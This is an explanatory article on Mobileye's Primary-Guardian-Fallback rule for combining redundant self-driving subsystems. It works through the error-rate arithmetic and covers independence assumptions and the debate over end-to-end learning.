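# Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback architecture for self-driving safety

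## The safety problem Mobileye set out to solve

Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) is a rule for combining three fallible subsystems of a self-driving car so that a mistake in one does not by itself produce a wrong decision. The Primary proposes an answer, such as where the car's lane runs. The Guardian checks whether that answer is valid. If the Guardian rejects it, the car uses the Fallback's answer instead. The rule comes from Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance chips and software.

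Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, its chief technology officer, presented PGF at the Driving AI event on 1 October 2024, in slides titled *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*. On 26 November they announced a paper, *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems*, written with Moran Molnar, Ilai Granot and Almog Shany. Shashua presented the idea at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas, in January 2025. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye still describes PGF as the method for combining its subsystems and plans to use it in Chauffeur, a forthcoming product that will let drivers take their eyes off the road.

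### Perception and driving policy

A self-driving system (SDS) consists of the sensors, software and computers that drive a car without a human. Its perception system detects what is around the car, including lanes and other road users. Its driving policy uses this information to choose what the car does. Mistakes in either can cause a crash, but Mobileye argues that engineers should treat the two kinds of mistake differently.

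Perception has a ground truth. Two people looking at the same road will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so engineers can count how often the system misses one, and fewer misses always make a better system. Driving policy is harder to judge because people can disagree about the right decision. At an intersection, one person may think the car should yield, while another thinks it should take its right of way and keep traffic moving. The safest policy also isn't always the best one. On a residential street lined with parked cars, a car would have to crawl to guarantee that it could stop for a child who shot out on an electric bike. Nobody drives like that, because people accept some risk to keep traffic moving.

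### A formal rule for safe actions

Mobileye's solution for driving policy is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) as a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care. They wanted a proof of safety because demonstrating it through test driving seemed infeasible. A car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show statistically that it causes one fatality per billion hours, which they estimated to be a thousandth of the human rate, and changing even one line of planning code would mean driving those miles again.

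RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. They cover hitting a car from behind, reckless cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and the duty to avoid an accident where one can do so without causing another. The rule about the car in front shows how the method works. Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the front car. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it starts to brake, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at $a$ during that time. After that it brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. The smallest safe gap is then

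$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.75 metres before it brakes and another 56.3 metres while braking. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so the safe gap is about 30 metres.

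If the gap falls below this value, the rear car must respond within its response time and then brake at no less than the minimum rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front. They go from one safe moment to the next and show that no collision can happen in between. The proof assumes that the front car does not reverse and does not brake harder than $b_{\max}$. The size of $b_{\max}$ is a choice. If it is unlimited, the last term vanishes, the gap in the example grows to 69 metres, and the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Traffic could not flow that way, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set such parameters.

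The proof also assumes that its inputs are correct, including the front car's speed and distance, which both come from perception. Suppose the front car is travelling at 20 metres per second but perception reports 25. The true safe gap is 44 metres, but the self-driving car will calculate 30, so a gap of 35 metres will pass its safety check despite being too short. If perception misses the front car altogether, the self-driving car won't calculate a gap at all. Shashua conceded in a 2020 Mobileye post, *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, that a glitch in perception can still cause an accident even when the decision-making is taken care of.

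### Two separate channels

In the same post, Shashua roughly estimated how rare such glitches would have to be, using mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of driving hours between one failure and the next. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and have about 6 million accidents with injuries. At an average of 10 miles per hour, that is about one such accident per 50,000 hours.

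Matching this figure would not be enough for a fleet operator. Shashua imagined 100,000 robotic shuttles, each on the road for five hours a day. If their MTBF were ten times the human one, the fleet would have an accident every day, and even at a thousand times it would have one every quarter. Shashua took the factor of a thousand, or 50 million hours, as the minimum. Camera systems on their own are nowhere near that. In slides for the CES talk, Mobileye put the MTBF of its first-generation system at roughly 5 to 10 hours and expected 500 to 1,000 from the camera part of the next. (The comparison is loose, since the human figure counts only accidents with injuries.)

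Mobileye hoped to close the gap with a design it calls True Redundancy. Many developers feed cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, into a single model of the car's surroundings. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) objects that sensors combined this way complement one another but do not back one another up, because the car still depends on one model. True Redundancy has two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar. Each has to detect everything that matters and build a complete model by itself, and the system applies RSS to each model separately. To check that either channel could drive alone, Mobileye ran two fleets of test cars, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar only. The combined car relies mainly on the camera channel, with the radar and lidar channel as a safety backup.

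Shashua compared the arrangement to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. If the two channels fail independently, the chance that both miss the same object is the product of their separate chances, which is far smaller than either. Mobileye also expects each channel to need much less validation data than a single fused system would.

### When the channels disagree

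Suppose the camera channel reports a stopped car ahead, but the radar and lidar channel reports an empty lane. Either the cameras have raised a false alarm or the other channel has missed the car, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

The cautious policy is to brake whenever either channel reports an obstacle. Multiplying the channels' small chances of missing an object depends on this policy, because only then must both miss it before the car drives into it. But the policy also makes their false alarm rates add up. At CES, Shashua gave the example of a car that has a camera, a radar and a lidar and is following another car. If it brakes whenever any one sensor indicates the need, unnecessary braking becomes about three times as likely. With one false alarm per 1,000 hours from each sensor, the car would brake unnecessarily about once every 333 hours.

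The obvious alternative is a two-out-of-three vote, in which the car brakes only if at least two sensors indicate the need, so a single false alarm or a single miss has no effect. But True Redundancy has only two channels. Splitting radar from lidar provides a third, but only where the car has both. *Mobileye Under the Hood* (Shashua, 2022) describes a configuration planned for 2025 that has all three kinds of sensor only towards the front and relies on cameras and radar everywhere else. Mobileye has since looked for additional votes in software too, for instance by running algorithms that recognise objects by their appearance alongside others that work from geometry.

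A vote also needs a yes-or-no question, and many of the questions a car must answer are not yes-or-no. If three subsystems each trace the lane ahead, they will produce three curves, probably all different, so there is no majority to follow. In its account of the Driving AI talk, Mobileye singles out lane geometry because so much of RSS depends on it. RSS measures positions relative to the lane, so a car that has the lane wrong may keep a safe distance from the wrong vehicle. Mobileye offers PGF as a way to extend the majority rule to such questions.

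### What counts as safe enough

The November 2024 paper presents PGF as part of a wider account of what a self-driving system must achieve. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's (2024) announcement of the paper, states two requirements. The system's MTBF must be at least as good as human statistics, and the system must eliminate unreasonable risk, with the provider being open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable. A trade publication's summary of the paper, aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, gives the same two requirements.

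The MTBF requirement is a minimum, much lower than the factor of a thousand that Shashua had asked for in 2020. Meeting it would mean that self-driving cars don't make the roads as a whole more dangerous than they are now. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give two reasons why this is insufficient. Statistics on human drivers include people who drive drunk or text at the wheel, so the average is a lenient standard for a machine that can do neither. People also expect drivers to take care in rare situations, which have little effect on an average.

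Mobileye's example is a baby lying on the road. Suppose a car meets this situation once in 100 million hours of driving (an invented figure) and its driving system runs the baby over every time. These failures would lower an MTBF of 50,000 hours by about 25 hours. The system would still do about as well on the statistical test, but no one would let it on the road.

Mobileye gives two tyres going flat at the same time as an example of a reasonable risk. That is also very rare, so rarity cannot be what separates the two cases. The difference is probably what people demand of a careful driver, who must stop for a baby but need not be constantly ready for a double puncture. Many cases between these two are harder to classify, and the requirement leaves the provider to draw the line and publish it. This is slightly at odds with Mobileye's position on driving policy, where it has asked regulators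 to define reasonable risk. Publishing the line at least gives regulators and courts something definite to dispute.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, uses the same underlying test as Mobileye to decide whether a system is ready for deployment. The paper describes this process as an assessment of the risk that remains.

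### Four kinds of error

To meet the two requirements, Mobileye sorts errors into four kinds and uses a different method for each. The CES slides describe this scheme, and Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* matches two of the methods to industry standards.

Planning errors are mistakes in driving policy, such as misreading what another driver intends. RSS deals with these errors, and Mobileye says it aims to have no unreasonable ones.

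Identifiable errors are faults the system can detect in itself, such as a broken sensor, a failed computer or corrupted memory. They belong to functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262. The system should catch as many of these faults as possible and then use spare components to bring the car to a safe stop on the shoulder. Functional safety does not cover the quality of decisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a car whose hardware and software run without a fault can still crash because of bad logic.

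Reproducible errors give no such warning. Every component works as designed and the system still gets the situation wrong, but engineers can easily recreate the failure on a test track. Safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448, covers this kind of error. The line between reasonable and unreasonable risk applies here, because engineers can stage the situations on the unreasonable side and correct the system until it handles them. The baby on the road is one of these situations. Carmakers have already tested Mobileye's imaging radar with a dummy lying on open road. They required detection beyond 130 metres, and Mobileye reports that the radar detected the dummy at 181 to 214 metres. That result covers only one sensor, and the complete system would still have to pass the same test.

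The remaining failures, which Mobileye calls black swans or sometimes "AI bugs", are ones that engineers can neither foresee nor easily reproduce. A network that has recognised thousands of trucks may fail to recognise another for no reason anyone can find. The failure triggers no fault signal, and engineers cannot stage a test for a situation they have not thought of. The only sign of trouble may be that another subsystem, built differently, produces a different result.

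PGF addresses only this last kind of error. It settles disagreements between subsystems when none has reported a fault, so that the car makes an error only if at least two of them fail together. It does not correct an overly optimistic RSS parameter or decide which risks are reasonable.

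## How the three subsystems reach a decision

The PGF rule is short enough to write out in full. In the form that Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz presented at Driving AI, it amounts to four steps:

1. The Primary works out an answer to a question, such as where the lane runs.
2. The Fallback works out its own answer to the same question.
3. The Guardian examines the Primary's answer and returns a verdict, valid or invalid.
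4. If the verdict is "valid", the car uses the Primary's answer. Otherwise it uses the Fallback's.

The system always outputs either the Primary's answer or the Fallback's, unaltered. The Guardian does not supply an answer.

### Braking

Suppose a car is following another and has to decide whether to brake hard. In an article about the Driving AI talk, Mobileye makes the camera the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the lidar the Fallback. The radar checks the camera's decision by making its own. If the two match, the camera's decision counts as valid. If they differ, the lidar decides. Since there are only two possible decisions, the lidar's must match either the camera's or the radar's.

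| Camera (Primary) | Radar (Guardian) | Lidar (Fallback) | Verdict on camera | PGF result | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake | brake | either | valid | brake | brake |
| don't brake | don't brake | either | valid | don't brake | don't brake |
| brake | don't brake | brake | invalid | brake | brake |
| brake | don't brake | don't brake | invalid | don't brake | don't brake |
| don't brake | brake | brake | invalid | brake | brake |
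| don't brake | brake | don't brake | invalid | don't brake | don't brake |

The last two columns match in every row, so for a yes-or-no question PGF is a two-out-of-three vote. It doesn't matter which sensor has which role, because all three votes count equally.

### Lane position

A vote on lane position can end without a majority. For example, one subsystem might place the centre of the lane 20 cm to the left of the car, another 10 cm to the left, and the third 1.5 metres to the right.

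PGF needs only two estimates, one from the Primary and one from the Fallback, and a yes-or-no judgement from the Guardian. If the Primary places the lane centre 20 cm too far left, the Guardian judges only whether that estimate is close enough to be valid, without having to locate the lane itself. If the Primary is off by 1.5 metres, a working Guardian rejects its estimate and the car uses the Fallback's.

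*Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to extend a vote, called inexact voting, in which the system follows an answer if a second one is similar enough. If no two of the three answers are similar enough, the voting unit outputs nothing and the car carries out a stopping manoeuvre planned in advance. This can happen even when nothing is broken, because subsystems built differently may give different answers. For a single number such as the lane offset, engineers could also take the median of the three estimates. If two of them are within 10 cm of the truth, the median must be too.

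Inexact voting and taking the median both fail when there is more than one good plan. If a box is lying in the road, one subsystem might plan to pass two metres to its left and another two metres to its right, while a third has not detected the box and plans to drive straight on. No two plans are similar enough for an inexact vote to choose one, and the median plan hits the box. In PGF, if the Primary plans to pass on the left, a working Guardian accepts the plan, whatever the Fallback would have done. If the Primary has not detected the box, the Guardian rejects its plan and the car follows the Fallback's.

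### Lanes or whole trajectories

The box example applies PGF to a planned path, while the slides apply it to lane prediction. Mobileye has described the rule at both levels. In its article, the Primary and the Fallback are each a complete self-driving system that outputs a trajectory, the route the car will follow over the next few seconds. In Driving Vision News's account of the CES talk, the PGF block takes in detected objects and map data, which is closer to the lane version. The two versions would need very different Guardians.

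A Guardian for lanes has a fairly well-defined task. It could compare the Primary's curve with the painted markings, a stored map or the paths of other cars. The lane has a ground truth, so engineers can measure the Guardian's mistakes on recorded drives. But this Guardian checks only the lane, so other road users and traffic lights would need their own checks, and the results would have to be consistent with one another. If the car replaces the Primary's lane with the Fallback's, it must also work out again which vehicles are in which lane before it applies RSS. A lane Guardian also would not detect a bad plan that the driving policy made from a correct lane.

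A Guardian for trajectories can catch a mistake from any stage, but it has more to check. Mobileye says only that this Guardian evaluates whether the trajectory is safe and feasible. *SafetyNet* (2021), a paper on a learned planner with a fallback layer, gives examples of such checks. In simulation, the learned planner's trajectories were discarded mainly because they left the drivable surface, touched an obstacle or the predicted position of another road user, left an infeasible gap, or required too abrupt a change in steering.

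Most of these checks require knowledge of the surroundings. If the Guardian took that knowledge from the Primary, it would approve a trajectory through a car that the Primary had missed. The Guardian therefore needs its own perception. It also needs rules for what counts as safe, and RSS is the obvious candidate. Mistakes by such a Guardian are also harder to identify. There is no single correct trajectory, so engineers have to define an acceptable one before they can measure how often the Guardian errs.

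### The error rate

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state as a theorem that if each PGF subsystem fails independently with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the combined system has an error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$, meaning at most some constant times $\varepsilon^2$. A vote also has an error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$. The slides leave out the constant, but it is easy to find by counting cases.

Let each subsystem fail with probability $e$, where failure means a wrong answer from the Primary or the Fallback, or a wrong verdict from the Guardian.

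If only one subsystem fails, the result is still right. When the Primary fails, the Guardian rejects its answer and the Fallback supplies a good one. When the Guardian fails, it rejects a good answer, but the Fallback supplies another. When the Fallback fails, the car doesn't use its answer.

The result is wrong whenever two or more of the subsystems fail. If the Primary and the Guardian fail, the Guardian accepts the Primary's bad answer, and the same happens if all three fail. If the Primary and the Fallback fail, the Guardian rejects the Primary's bad answer, but the car then uses the Fallback's, which is also bad. If the Guardian and the Fallback fail, the Guardian rejects the Primary's good answer and the car uses the Fallback's bad one.

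Each of the three pairs fails alone with probability $e^2(1-e)$, and all three subsystems fail with probability $e^3$. The total is

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3,$$

exactly as for a two-out-of-three vote. If $e$ is 0.001, the combined system is wrong about 3 times in a million, compared with 1,000 times in a million for each subsystem alone.

Real subsystems won't all be equally reliable. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, give the formula for a vote among subsystems with failure probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$:

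$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3$$

Counting cases for PGF gives the same expression. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 test encounters. Because a sensor with no misses so far could still miss later, they estimate the three probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The vote then fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Showing this by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many as in the sensor tests. Both the estimated failure rate and the reduction in testing depend on the sensors' errors being independent.

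### From decisions to hours

Three in a million is a probability per decision, whereas MTBF is measured in hours. The two are easy to confuse, and even Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give "one in 1000 hours" as an example of a failure probability, although it is a rate.

At ten decisions a second, the pace of Mobileye's planner in 2017, a car makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each had an independent 3-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the car would make a wrong decision about every nine hours. But successive decisions use almost the same data, so errors tend to come in runs, and a mistake that lasts a tenth of a second often does no harm. The nine-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how often the car would crash.

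One solution is to count dangerous situations instead of decisions. Werling and colleagues give the example of a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, which their system might encounter once every 50 hours. If a PGF system failed in 3 out of a million such encounters, and every failure led to a collision, this situation alone would cause a collision about once every 17 million hours. Their illustrative safety target is six times stricter, at 5 failures in 10 million encounters.

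Other failures can begin at any moment, and then it matters how long they last. Suppose each subsystem begins to fail $\lambda$ times per hour and each failure lasts $\tau$ hours. At any given moment, a subsystem is in a failed state with a probability of about $\lambda\tau$. For a given pair, the rate at which one starts to fail while the other is already failing is therefore about $2\lambda^2\tau$. PGF has three such pairs, so

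$$\text{MTBF} \approx \frac{1}{6\lambda^2\tau}.$$

If each subsystem fails once in 1,000 hours and every failure lasts an hour, the combined mean time between failures (MTBF) is about 167,000 hours. If every failure lasts a second, the MTBF is 600 million hours. Reaching the 50 million hours that Shashua took as a minimum in 2020 would require failures to last no more than 12 seconds on average, even if they were fully independent.

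Multiplying the subsystems' MTBFs leaves out how long each failure lasts. Weast (2020) multiplies the MTBFs of two independent sensing channels, 10,000 hours each, and gets 100 million hours for the pair in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, a paper from Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. For a single pair, this is correct if each failure lasts half an hour. If each lasted ten hours, the result would be 5 million hours, below Weast's goal of 10 million.

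### The Guardian's two errors

So far the Guardian has had a single failure probability, but it can be wrong in two ways, by accepting a bad answer or by rejecting a good one. In the braking example, both errors happen when the radar misjudges whether to brake. For lanes and trajectories, the two errors can have very different probabilities, and engineers can reduce one by allowing more of the other. A Guardian that accepts only lane positions within 10 cm of its own expectation will accept few bad answers but reject many good ones. Widening the tolerance to 50 cm makes it accept more bad answers and reject fewer good ones.

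Let $p$ and $f$ be the failure probabilities of the Primary and the Fallback, $a$ the chance that the Guardian accepts a bad answer, and $b$ the chance that it rejects a good one. If all these errors are independent, the result is wrong with probability

$$pa + p(1-a)f + (1-p)bf.$$

The first term covers cases where the Primary gives a bad answer and the Guardian accepts it. The second covers cases where the Guardian correctly rejects a bad answer but the Fallback is also wrong. The third covers cases where the Guardian rejects a good answer and the Fallback supplies a bad one.

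Suppose $p$ and $f$ are 0.001 and $a$ and $b$ are 0.01. The system's decision is then wrong about 2.1 times in 100,000. That error rate is seven times higher than with a Guardian as reliable as the other two subsystems, but still almost 50 times lower than with the Primary alone, so even a mediocre Guardian is useful. The car uses the Fallback in about 1.1% of decisions, and the Primary was right in ten out of eleven of these.

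These unnecessary rejections do little harm as long as the Fallback is good. If the Fallback is instead a much simpler system that fails one time in ten, and the other figures stay the same, the result is wrong about 1.1 times in 1,000, slightly more often than with the Primary alone. The Guardian still catches 99% of the Primary's mistakes, but it also replaces so many good decisions with those of a poor Fallback that the benefit disappears. The Fallback therefore has to be reliable unless the Guardian very rarely rejects a good answer.

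Even a safe Fallback may make the ride less pleasant. In *SafetyNet*'s simulations, the fallback layer cut collisions by 95%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%.

### Switching to the Fallback

The error formulas treat each decision in isolation. A moving car needs time and space to switch from one answer to another, and the rule alone doesn't specify how to switch.

Mobileye's architecture has no check on the Fallback, since the Guardian judges only the Primary. Drago and colleagues analyse a related design in which the monitor checks both. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) proposes a way of adding checks and fallbacks to a car's decision-making that also verifies every fallback option except the last. That option is an emergency stop, which is not verified because nothing remains to replace it.

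Adding this check to PGF would help when the Primary and the Fallback are both wrong, but it would make unnecessary stops more likely. Suppose the Guardian is mistaken about where the road runs and rejects a correct answer from the Primary. It would probably reject a correct answer from the Fallback for the same reason, and the car would have to stop even though two of its three subsystems were right. Without the check, the car would follow the Fallback, so the two correct subsystems would outvote the Guardian.

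The car must also be able to follow the Fallback's trajectory when the switch comes. Suppose the Primary starts to overtake a truck that the Fallback would have stayed behind. If the Guardian rejects the manoeuvre halfway through, the car can't follow a plan that starts from the middle of the original lane, so the Fallback has to keep planning from the car's current position.

Even then, the rejection may come too late. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s² needs 52 metres to stop. If the Guardian detects a stationary vehicle only 40 metres away, even a perfect Fallback cannot stop the car in time and can only swerve, if there is room. The Guardian therefore has to reject a dangerous plan while the Fallback can still avoid a collision.

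*Better Safe Than Sorry* deals with this by attaching a fail-safe trajectory to a manoeuvre such as a lane change. Before the car begins the manoeuvre, a verifier checks whether this trajectory overlaps with any position another vehicle could reach in the worst case. If it does, the car doesn't make the manoeuvre. The method avoided collisions in simulation even when a component gave unsafe commands, though only in scenarios the researchers had constructed by hand.

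The car could also switch back and forth between the Primary and the Fallback. If the Primary's lane is close to the limit of what the Guardian accepts, small changes in the data could reverse the Guardian's decision several times a second, and the car would weave even though each plan might be safe on its own. One remedy in *Better Safe Than Sorry* is to continue along the last approved trajectory during a brief failure, which is possible because each plan covers some time ahead. According to Werling and colleagues, the BMW system strongly resembles PGF but switches to a safe fallback trajectory only if the car violates at least two safety constraints, each calculated from a different sensor channel, so a false alarm from one sensor is not enough to cause a switch.

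Engineers could also keep the Fallback in control for a few seconds after each switch. This would stop the weaving, but the car would spend more time following answers that no other subsystem checks. In the earlier illustration, the Fallback handled 1.1% of decisions. If the waiting period raised this to 10%, the Fallback's mistakes would make about 1 in 10,000 decisions wrong, nearly five times the earlier error rate from all causes.

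## What the argument requires of learned components

The arithmetic behind PGF is sound, but it applies to a real car only if four premises hold. Engineers must have measured how often each subsystem fails and found the rate to be low. The subsystems must fail almost independently, and the rule that combines them must be simple enough to trust. There must also be a definition of a correct action, which Mobileye takes from RSS. The subsystems rely heavily on neural networks, which learn from examples, so nobody can confirm the premises by reading their code.

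The combining rule is the easiest part of PGF to accept because it is a single if-statement. For the two-out-of-three voter in their example, Werling and colleagues call for static analysis, which inspects the code without running it, and for tests that execute every line and branch. They then assume that the voter works exactly as specified. Engineers could justify the same assumption for the PGF switch, but not for the Guardian. The voter only counts yes-or-no requests, while the Guardian has to judge a lane or a trajectory, probably using its own learned perception. Engineers therefore have to measure the Guardian's mistakes, just as they measure those of the Primary and the Fallback.

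### Common mistakes and rare correct behaviour

Mobileye combines separate parts because it doubts that one network can become reliable enough. The main alternative is end-to-end learning, which trains a single network to turn raw sensor input directly into driving. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give Tesla as the example, and call Mobileye's own design a compound AI system, meaning it consists of several separately trained or programmed components.

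They object first to what an end-to-end network learns. In the version they criticise, the network receives the video so far, $x$, and learns to predict the path a human driver would take next, $y$. Training maximises $P(y \mid x)$, the probability the network gives to the path the driver took. At a stop sign, most drivers slow down without stopping completely. If 80 drivers out of 100 do this (an invented figure), training teaches the network to give the rolling stop a probability of 80%, and a car that follows the most probable path will roll through every time. More data of the same kind will not help, because 80% is already an accurate estimate of how often drivers do this.

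Mobileye relies on RSS to separate correct behaviour from incorrect. RSS identifies dangerous behaviour, but none of its five rules concerns stop signs. At an empty junction with a clear view, a car can roll past a stop sign and still keep a safe distance from everyone. RSS alone therefore does not define a correct action, and a Mobileye car also needs traffic law.

A defender of end-to-end learning can reply that the objection applies only to pure imitation. Developers can remove rolling stops from the training data or reward full stops in simulation. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz themselves point out that developers of language models do something similar when they train on human feedback. They answer that this only moves the hand-written rules from the car to the training process. That move still matters, because engineers can inspect a rule that runs in the car and show that it always applies,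 but they have to measure how reliably a trained system follows one.

The better reply is that a compound system loses information, because it passes on only what its designers chose to represent, such as positions, speeds and lanes. A pedestrian's glance may not be passed from perception to driving policy, whereas an end-to-end network can learn to use it. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz accept that built-in abstractions reduce variance, the error from fitting the training examples too closely, but add bias, the error from a model too simple for reality. More data reduces variance but not bias, so the case for end-to-end learning should grow stronger as fleets collect more driving data.

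Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz counter that the remaining failures may be spread over so many rare events that fixing any one hardly changes the total. They cited public tracking data on Tesla's 12.5 software, which showed only incremental progress. Those data are now more than two years old and cannot show how much a larger network with more data will reduce failures.

### The shortcut learning example

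Another objection concerns cars with several kinds of sensor. If one sensor is easier to learn from than the others, a network trained on all of them together may depend on it and neglect the rest. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz call this the shortcut learning problem and illustrate it with a small model in which every variable is +1 or −1. The correct answer $y$ takes either value with equal probability. Each of the three sensors has an error term, $r_1$, $r_2$ or $r_3$, which is −1 with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and +1 otherwise. The inputs are

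$$x_1 = y\,r_1, \qquad x_2 = y\,r_2, \qquad x_3 = y\,r_3\,x_4\,x_5,$$

where $x_4$ and $x_5$ are coin flips. The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ represent radar and lidar, and each gives the answer directly, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$. The other three represent the camera. Any one or two of them look random, but the product of all three is $y\,r_3$, which is the right answer with the same error rate. If $y$ is +1, $x_4$ is −1, $x_5$ is +1 and there is no error, then $x_3$ is −1 and the product is +1.

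According to the theorem, the error is $O(\varepsilon^2)$ if a small network is trained on each sensor separately and the three outputs are combined by a vote. If one network is instead trained on all the inputs together by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network in small steps, its error stays at about $\varepsilon$ for a time of $T/\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the time it takes to learn from the camera alone. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, that is 1,000 times $T$.

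The delay arises because the joint network soon has little left to learn from. It can reduce its error to $\varepsilon$ using radar and lidar alone. When these two sensors agree, they are almost always right, and when they disagree, the network has to guess. Only the camera can resolve these disagreements, which occur in about one example in 500. The other 499 provide almost no training signal for learning the difficult product.

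The theorem supports a much narrower claim than the one Mobileye draws from it. It is about the speed of learning, and a single network could still reach the lower error eventually. A product of random signs is unusually hard to learn because no part of it helps predict the answer, whereas a pair of tail lights in a camera image suggests a car. Developers can avoid the problem and keep the single network, for instance by training the camera part first or by hiding the radar and lidar inputs in some of the examples. The model doesn't apply to a car with only cameras, which is how Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz describe Tesla's. It does give developers of multi-sensor networks a good reason to check that the network uses every sensor.

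Mobileye's network has an additional, end-to-end output that produces control commands directly. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider this output acceptable as a redundant component with a low MTBF. Because the same network also produces the perception results, the two outputs will probably share some mistakes.

### Approximate independence

The theorem for PGF assumes independent failures, but the argument can survive a weaker condition. The 2017 paper on RSS assumed only that two subsystems fail together at most $c$ times as often as they would if they were independent:

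$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c \, P(\text{first fails}) \, P(\text{second fails}).$$

The paper applied this to three subsystems voting on whether a situation is dangerous. If each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most $p$, the vote misses it with probability at most $3cp^2$. The same bound holds for false alarms, so the chance of either error is at most $6cp^2$. The paper therefore estimated that about 100,000 test examples for each subsystem could replace a billion for the whole system. That estimate holds only if $c$ is small. If $c$ were 100, each subsystem would need ten times as many examples.

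The case for a small $c$ was that different sensors have different weaknesses. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar detect objects that aren't there, because droplets reflect the lidar's light. These errors do not compound in a vote on braking, because only misses matter when there is a real obstacle, and the lidar is more likely to err towards braking.

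That defence does not apply to the questions Mobileye designed PGF for. If fog shifts the camera's estimate of the lane a metre to the left and the lidar's a metre to the right, both are wrong, and a Guardian that rejects one only replaces it with the other. For lanes and trajectories, PGF therefore needs a stronger form of independence than a braking vote does.

Even a small share of common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several subsystems fail together, greatly increases the combined error. Suppose each subsystem fails with probability 0.001, and 1% of these failures strike all three at once. Shared failures then occur 10 times in a million, and the remaining failures coincide by chance about 3 times in a million. The combined error therefore rises from 3 to about 13 in a million. In the 2017 paper's terms, $c$ is about 11.

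Shared failures would also limit the benefit of better subsystems. If each subsystem failed only once in 10,000 decisions and 1% of the failures were still shared, the combined error rate would fall to about 1 in a million, a thirteenfold improvement. If the failures were fully independent, the improvement would be hundredfold.

### What the subsystems have in common

Some shared causes of failure come from the surroundings. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar algorithms both sometimes have trouble distinguishing a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a stopped car. Heat may be another shared cause, since temperature shifts the calibration of both radar and lidar, according to studies reviewed in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026)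 recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers, not just by the number of sensors.

Other shared causes of error come from how developers build the system. Mobileye's cars use a map compiled from other cars' observations. If roadworks have moved the lanes and the Primary follows the old map, a Guardian that checks lanes against the same map will approve the mistake. A flaw in the software that prepares networks for the chip could also distort several subsystems without triggering the fault signal that a failed chip would.

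Training labels can have the same effect. Mobileye produces many of its labels automatically with an offline system that can look ahead in a recording and may also use an expensive lidar. This should make the labels better, but if the system regularly misses some unusual kind of trailer, every network trained on its labels may miss it too. Mobileye also uses a large offline "teacher" network to train smaller "student" networks for its different products. If the Primary and the Fallback in one car had the same teacher, they would probably miss some of the same things. In the example from Werling and colleagues, the radar, lidar and camera networks learn from separate datasets, and engineers also check the training tools for errors.

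Training networks on separate data may not be enough to make their errors independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and measured the correlation between their errors, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. The correlation was 0.71 when both networks had the same training data, and still 0.58 when they had different data, architectures and starting weights. At 0.58, when one network misread a letter, the other also misread it about six times in ten, compared with one in ten if their errors had been independent.

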